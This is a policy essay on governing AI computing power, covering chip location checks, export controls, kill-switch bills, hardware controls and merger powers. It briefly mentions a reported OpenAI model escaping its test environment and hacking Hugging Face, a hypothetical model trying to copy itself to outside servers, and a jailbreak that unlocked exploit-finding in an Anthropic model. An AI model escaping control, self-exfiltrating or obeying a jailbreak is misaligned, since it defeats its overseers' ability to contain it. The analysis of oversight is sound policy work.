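The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless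 the key has leaked. The method does not detect remote use, such as someone in Beijing using a chip in Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical talks that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is an interested party too, but his account is plausible because data centre chips can already sign messages to prove their identity.

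Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors in chips would give hackers a way in. That objection applies better to some proposals than to this bill, because a chip can report its location without anyone being able to switch it off remotely. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry. The week before it made this argument, China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and a legal duty to track chips would support that suspicion. Three security companies that support the bill argue that location verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, but they develop location technology and would profit from the requirement.

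The Chip Security Act has come close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing objected that American curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval lawmakers needed agreed to three such bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, because Senator Jim Banks named its Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton, as one of the colleagues whose measures were in the defence bill (Prokerala, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). The Senate had not yet passed the defence bill when Banks spoke.

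### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese demand for American chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Nvidia and AMD would probably not have applied to sell 3.4 million chips in half a year if their customers had been satisfied with Chinese ones. Smuggling suggests the same thing, since buyers do not take legal risks for products they can easily replace. This evidence shows that the controls made computing power scarcer in China, but it is weaker evidence of how far Chinese AI fell behind as a result, because developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better software.

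DeepSeek is the usual example. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek reach the frontier of AI, and that the Chinese military now uses DeepSeek's models. He concluded that the Commerce Department should enforce the H200 conditions strictly, even if that ended the sales. But if technical support helped that much, limits on hardware alone will achieve less than their supporters hope.

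Critics also argue that the controls created a market for Chinese chipmakers. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late because domestic chips had already taken over, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and it kept out H20s and H200s that Washington had licensed, so American policy cannot explain all of Nvidia's decline in China. The critics can answer that Beijing was able to refuse those chips only because the controls had given Chinese suppliers time and customers.

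The policy changes are harder to defend. Within a year the Trump administration banned the H20 and then licensed it, dropped a worldwide rule without replacing it, and opened H200 sales for a fee. It also suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies in the trade deal that eased the Nexperia dispute. A strict ban held for years might have kept China short of computing power, while steady sales might have kept its developers dependent on Nvidia. Frequent changes instead give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers and still let some American chips through. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures in the defence bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the administration could not offer them in trade talks.

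## Whether merger powers could serve safety rules for AI computing power

Export controls on chips depend on the buyer's country. A safety rule for compute would have to cover American developers too, because an AI system can cause an accident, escape its operators' control or help a criminal no matter who owns the chips. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was an American company testing its own models, so neither merger review nor chip export controls would normally have applied.

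Governments and researchers have proposed four main safety measures for AI computing power. Companies could be required to report large clusters and training runs, or to get a licence for them. Cloud companies could be required to check who their customers are. Chipmakers could build limits into their chips, and officials could be given the power to order an emergency halt.

### The proposals and their legal status

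Reporting rules have gone furthest in law. The EU's AI Act gives developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual chip calculations) extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Joe Biden required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees. Ansari (2026), in the engineering survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that all three governments relied on figures from the companies themselves.

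A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes licensing as part of a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", along with a chip registry, production quotas and caps on what chips can do. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

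Identity checks would make cloud companies find out who their large customers are and what they want the chips for, much as banks do with account holders. The 2023 order required such checks on foreign customers, and Chinese buyers of licensed H200 chips must now screen their own customers in a similar way. If one cloud company turns a customer away, the customer can split its work among several others, so the checks are weak unless the companies compare records.

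Limits built into chips are still only proposals. Congress has come close to requiring chips to report their location, but neither American nor EU law requires a chip to count its calculations or to stop working when a government withdraws permission.

Members of Congress have tried several times to create a power to halt AI models in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill in July 2026 that would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

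In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A single objection stops a bill on that route, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but senators expected neither proposal to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

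Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On 29 September, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled. That day Trump and the heads of leading AI companies instead agreed a voluntary pact that includes independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

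The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects AI development on its present course to end in human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work, and then use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They concede that this would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They argue that a government that rejects their forecast might still want the switch, since building it would not commit the government to using it. The risk is that a government could also use the switch to silence critics or favour one company.

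### What the hardware can do now

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related measures on a scale from deployable today to speculative. Eight of them show the pattern.

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show who hired how many chips, and for how long | Now | Miss privately owned data centres |
| Site inspection | Let officials see the equipment | Now | Takes many staff and is not continuous |
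| Workload classification | Infer from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training | Now, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against disguise |
| Customer identity checks | Show who is behind a large order | Near term | Customers can split orders |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Measure the size of a run without trusting the developer | Needs research | No working prototype |
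| Proof of training | Let an inspector replay parts of a run from saved snapshots | Needs research | Unfinished protocols |
| Expiring chip licence | Slow or stop a chip whose digital permit lapses | Needs research | Owners can attack a chip they hold |
| Approval by several governments | Start a run only after each has signed digitally | Speculative | No prototype, and no answer if one government fails to reply |

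The measures that work today are mostly for monitoring cooperative companies. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the data came from operators who had no reason to hide the training. A regulator dealing with an uncooperative company would need measures that still require research.

Adding the circuits for an expiring licence is the easy part. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The chip would check regularly for a valid permit and stop working properly without one, or, in a milder version, slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial idea is not new.

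Security is much harder, because the owner holds the chip and can probe it, cut it open or feed it the wrong voltage. Ansari argues that protection can be imperfect as long as cheating costs a company more than compliance, and tampering by a government with chips on its own territory leaves evidence. This is a sensible standard, and international inspectors apply a similar one to nuclear material. But the prospect of leaving evidence may not deter a country that plans to quit an agreement.

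Time is the other constraint. One estimate in the survey is that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use have them. On that timeline, if the chip companies had a firm mandate in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, developers could keep using older chips without them.

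### The argument for carrying merger powers over

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua made the best-known case for compute as a target for competition regulators in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. They wrote about market power and did not claim that merger review could stop a dangerous training run. Extending their case to safety takes six steps, and the last two go beyond what they wrote.

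1. Compute drives AI progress. The amount used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2021.
2. Regulators can count it. Chips and data centres are physical and bulky, whereas the value of data depends on its quality, age and uniqueness, and nobody has a good measure of talent.
3. A few companies control it. Chipmaking has several bottlenecks, and three American companies had 61% of the cloud market in 2022.
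4. Regulators can change who holds it. They can order a company to sell a data centre or give rivals access to one, but engineers whom they transfer to a new employer may resign.
5. Governments have already stopped or reshaped deals between these companies.
6. The laws, staff and routines behind those decisions could therefore enforce safety rules as well.

The Emcore and Groq deals support the fourth step, because in both, the know-how was harder to recover than the equipment or the licence. A regulator who wants a lasting remedy is better off acting on equipment.

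Counting chips is harder than the article suggests. Belfield and Hua credited Intel with 62% of the GPU market and Nvidia with 20%, figures that probably include the graphics processors in ordinary laptops. A year earlier, the CMA had counted only data centre GPUs and put Nvidia's share above 90%. Officials must therefore decide which chips matter before counting them, because the choice greatly affects the result. Chips are also easier to count at the factory than after several resales, as the search for Megaspeed's servers showed.

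*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023), a later version of the article, added that opposition from one authority, or even a long investigation by it, will probably stop a worldwide deal. Of the points about mergers, this one bears most on the fifth step.

### Where merger powers stop working

All of that leverage comes from a legal default. Companies may not complete a notifiable merger until the authorities have cleared it, so officials can hold it up by doing nothing. A developer who has lawfully bought or rented chips needs no such clearance to start training, so officials would have to act to stop it.

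When a government is trying to stop a training run, delay favours the developer. Intel's agreement to buy Tower expired after 546 days without a Chinese decision. A 90-day training run started on the first day of that wait would have finished about 15 months before the agreement expired. The quickest prohibition among the chip cases, Trump's order against Broadcom, came 42 days after Qualcomm asked for a review, when the same run would have been almost half complete.

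Legislators could reverse the default by requiring a licence before a large training run. A developer would then have to wait for an answer before starting, as merging companies do. But officials could also hold up a company indefinitely without giving reasons, the power that made SAMR's reviews so contentious. A licensing law would therefore need a deadline that officials cannot pause at will, and it would have to say whether the developer may start if the deadline passes. Letting the developer start would suit companies, but an understaffed agency might then let unsafe runs go ahead without review, while making the developer wait could allow the same agency to delay the whole industry.

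Existing laws are also poorly suited to AI safety. Merger control mainly concerns competition, and investment screening applies only when there is a buyer, so neither covers a domestic company that trains a dangerous model on its own chips. China's merger test is broader, but it still applies only to mergers.

Governments have stretched security laws before, as Treasury did over Qualcomm's research budget and the Dutch minister did over Nexperia. An official who feared an AI accident could try to stretch them too, but any resulting order would rest on an untested reading of the law, as the Dutch one did.

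Finally, judging an AI model requires different knowledge from judging a merger. The CMA could work out how Nvidia might profit from weakening Arm's licensees by comparing royalties with chip profits. Deciding whether a half-trained model would deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen requires experiments on the model. The CMA can compel companies to hand over documents, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for danger, depends on developers' consent. Merger officials can also ask customers and rivals how a deal would affect them. In a safety case, customers may have noticed nothing, and rivals may be taking the same risk.

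### Halting a run on 100,000 chips within 30 days

Suppose an American company is training a model on 100,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips in a Texas data centre. The run should take 90 days. On the 30th day, an engineer warns the government that an early version of the model has tried to copy itself to outside servers. Officials want the run stopped within 30 days of the warning.

If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the cluster does about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. The run would have crossed the EU's threshold on its third day and reached about 10²⁶ calculations by the time of the warning. The government cannot easily overlook a site like this, because it draws 140 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

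| Step | Days after the warning | American power that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | None specific to safety at federal level | A duty to report the run and the incident |
| Information | 1–7 | Orders to companies to answer questions | A deadline shorter than the run |
| Legal ground | 8–12 | Export controls, investment screening | A law that covers a domestic accident |
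| Order | 15 | None designed for this | Authority to stop training |
| Monitoring | 15 onwards | Power and cloud records, inspection by consent or warrant | A right of entry and trained inspectors |
| Appeal | 15–30 | Ordinary courts | A rule on whether the run stops meanwhile |
| Relocation | Any time | Export controls on chips | Clear control over copies of the model |

Merger authorities learn of most large deals because the companies must file, but here the government found out only by luck, when an engineer chose to speak. A developer subject to the EU's AI Act would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model would pass the threshold, so the Commission would have known about the training run before the engineer spoke, but not about the incident.

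Officials next need to know who controls the chips and what the chips are being used for. The cloud company can answer part of this from its billing records in an afternoon, if it is willing to share them. The FTC can compel answers, as it did when it studied AI partnerships in January 2024, but it gave those companies 45 days to respond. On that timetable, the replies would arrive 15 days after the government's own deadline.

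A legal ground is harder to find, because there is no merger to review and no foreign owner for CFIUS to investigate. Export controls come closest, as a June 2026 case involving Anthropic shows. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security holes in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department then put export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, the controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

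The episode is the best evidence that an American government can take a leading AI model out of use quickly without a new law. It also shows that the warning can come from another company. But the order halted the model only by accident, since Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been running the identity checks that safety advocates want. The order also worked by cutting off users, and a model in training has none. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, so a similar order might disrupt the company's staff, but it would not require anyone to switch off the chips.

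Some officials would try the courts instead. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an order to halt the development of OpenAI's models, arguing that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He filed in a state court in Highlands County (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). A judge can act faster than Congress, but would first have to accept that a law written for something else covers the danger. Enforcing a Florida order against a data centre in Texas would also lead to another dispute.

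The House bill from Lieu and Moran would supply the missing authority if the cybersecurity agency's rules covered models still in training. If a company ignored an order issued on day 15, with 45 days of training left, the fines could reach $900 million. Renting the chips for those 45 days would cost about $216 million at an assumed $2 an hour each, so the fines would raise the total cost of finishing to about five times that amount. Most companies would stop, but one that expected finishing first to be worth several billion dollars might not, and the government would then need a court to enforce the order directly.

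Monitoring is easy if the company switches the whole cluster off, because the site's power use drops sharply. It is much harder if the order covers one run and the company is still allowed to use the chips for other work. Inspectors would then have to tell a forbidden training job from a permitted one. Today's classifiers do this reliably only when operators are not trying to hide anything.

The company would probably sue. Its claim is stronger than Broadcom's was, because it holds a contract for the chips and owns the model, which should give it the procedural rights that Ralls won. In a merger case, the deal usually stays on hold during litigation. Here, if a judge suspended the order for 45 days, the run would finish. Leaving the order in force would cost the company $4.8 million a day in idle chips, and the engineer's warning might be wrong. A halt law should specify in advance whether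 an order stays in force during a lawsuit, and perhaps provide compensation for a company that wins.

The chips would be slow to move abroad, since 100,000 of them fill about 12,500 servers. But a saved copy of the model, with everything needed to resume training, might take up 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. The company would still need a comparable cluster elsewhere. Few companies can rent one out and the largest are American, so the US government could ask them to refuse. The concentration that Belfield and Hua described helps most here.

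Even if training stopped on day 30, the company's servers would still hold a model with two-thirds of its planned training. That model may already have the ability that worried the engineer. Officials would have to secure every copy, and neither a merger order nor an export licence gives them an established procedure for doing so.

### Safety conditions on merger approvals

Governments could attach safety conditions to merger approvals. If a large cloud company wanted to buy a chip designer, for example, the authority could approve the purchase on condition that the merged company report every customer using more than 10,000 advanced chips, check those customers' identities and refuse to run unsafe computing jobs. Companies often accept terms that no court would impose, because their merger agreement sets a deadline for completing the deal. None of the published conditions in the chip cases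 concerns AI accidents.

The first problem is that a competition authority is legally supposed to use merger conditions to repair the harm to competition it has found. A company would have a good case in court against an unrelated condition, and if it accepted one anyway, it would be yielding to pressure rather than law. CFIUS and the British investment screeners have more room, because they deal with security and already impose reporting duties and outside monitors. But they can set conditions only on the deals they review, and CFIUS does not review domestic purchases.

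Legislators could fix this without rewriting merger law. Britain's Enterprise Act, which ministers used in the Arm case, lets them add public interest grounds by an order that Parliament approves. Ministers added the stability of the financial system in 2008, during the banking crisis, and the ability to respond to public health emergencies in 2020. They could add AI safety in the same way. A minister could then accept safety promises openly, on a ground that Parliament had debated.

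Secrecy is a serious objection to using merger powers for safety rules. SAMR withheld two of its seven conditions on Nvidia and Mellanox, and American lawmakers were still asking about them six years later. CFIUS does not publish its agreements either. If a safety condition is secret, outside researchers cannot check whether it works, and other governments cannot tell whether it is really meant to favour local companies. Publishing the duties and withholding only details such as the layout of a data centre would answer most of this objection, provided that the authority had to justify each omission to a court.

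Trade politics is harder to keep out of merger conditions, as the timing of SAMR's case against Nvidia suggests. Washington has loosened its own technology controls in return for Chinese concessions, so it might trade away a safety condition too. A condition would be less useful in trade negotiations if it had a fixed expiry date, public findings and a technical body to rule on breaches. But a government that values that leverage has no reason to accept those limits.

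There is no good reply to the objection that merger conditions would cover too few companies. They bind only companies that merge, so a developer that grows by raising money and renting chips would never face one. Nvidia's deal with Groq also showed how much a company can obtain without a merger, by licensing technology and hiring staff. A condition on a major supplier would reach much further because it would affect every customer, but regulators could impose one only when that supplier tried to make an acquisition. At most, merger conditions could give officials practice. Officials who had spent five years checking one cloud company's customer reports would know much more about how to write a general rule.

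### What an agreement between states would have to add

A government with a large market can usually block a merger on its own. The FTC, the European Commission and the CMA, for example, could each have stopped Nvidia's purchase of Arm. But an AI training run can go ahead in any country willing to host it. If the American government stopped a run in Texas and another country offered equivalent chips, the run would only be delayed. An agreement to halt training runs would therefore need to include every state that could host a large cluster.

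There are few such states for now, because so few companies make advanced chips. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would accept controls on the best chips, and an international agency would check compliance. The proposal depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated, which China is spending heavily to change. If a chip treaty did not become enforceable until 2035, other countries might already be able to make the chips they needed.

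Members would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous run and keep updating the definition, because every year developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Developers can also train a large model in private and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold, or put more computing into running a model after training. They can also split up a run. A study in Ansari's survey calculated that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing. This could work if the panel can decide quickly, but each revision would make some developers' existing plans illegal.

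Sceptics such as the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller think attempts to govern AI computing power will fail. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over all computing infrastructure. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. For the next few years, the objection probably doesn't hold for training runs on 100,000 chips, because they need buildings and power stations that satellites can see. It is stronger against a treaty meant to last decades.

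Each treaty member would need proof that the others had stopped, without giving away its own models or military secrets. Inspectors can already count chips and read electricity meters, but methods for checking what the chips calculated are still being researched. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. One interim idea is for inspectors to replay samples of a training run on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, which would require the two governments to agree on who builds it.

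Control of the switch may be the hardest term to settle. If chips stopped working without a permit from Washington, other governments would be buying equipment that a rival could turn off. Nuclear inspectors have no such power over reactors. Some engineers propose that permits require approval from several governments, or a majority of them. If permits required unanimous approval, any one member could stop everybody's AI development, a stronger veto than SAMR has ever had over mergers. A majority rule would avoid that, but the United States and China would each have to accept that it could be outvoted.

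The agreement would also need a rule against retaliation. A country that reported a dangerous run in a larger neighbour could face the kind of retaliation that followed the Dutch order on Nexperia. Members could promise not to answer a safety finding with trade measures, and agree in advance on a panel to hear complaints within weeks. The promise would have little effect unless the largest members had something to lose by breaking it, such as access to chips or to the inspectors' findings about their rivals.
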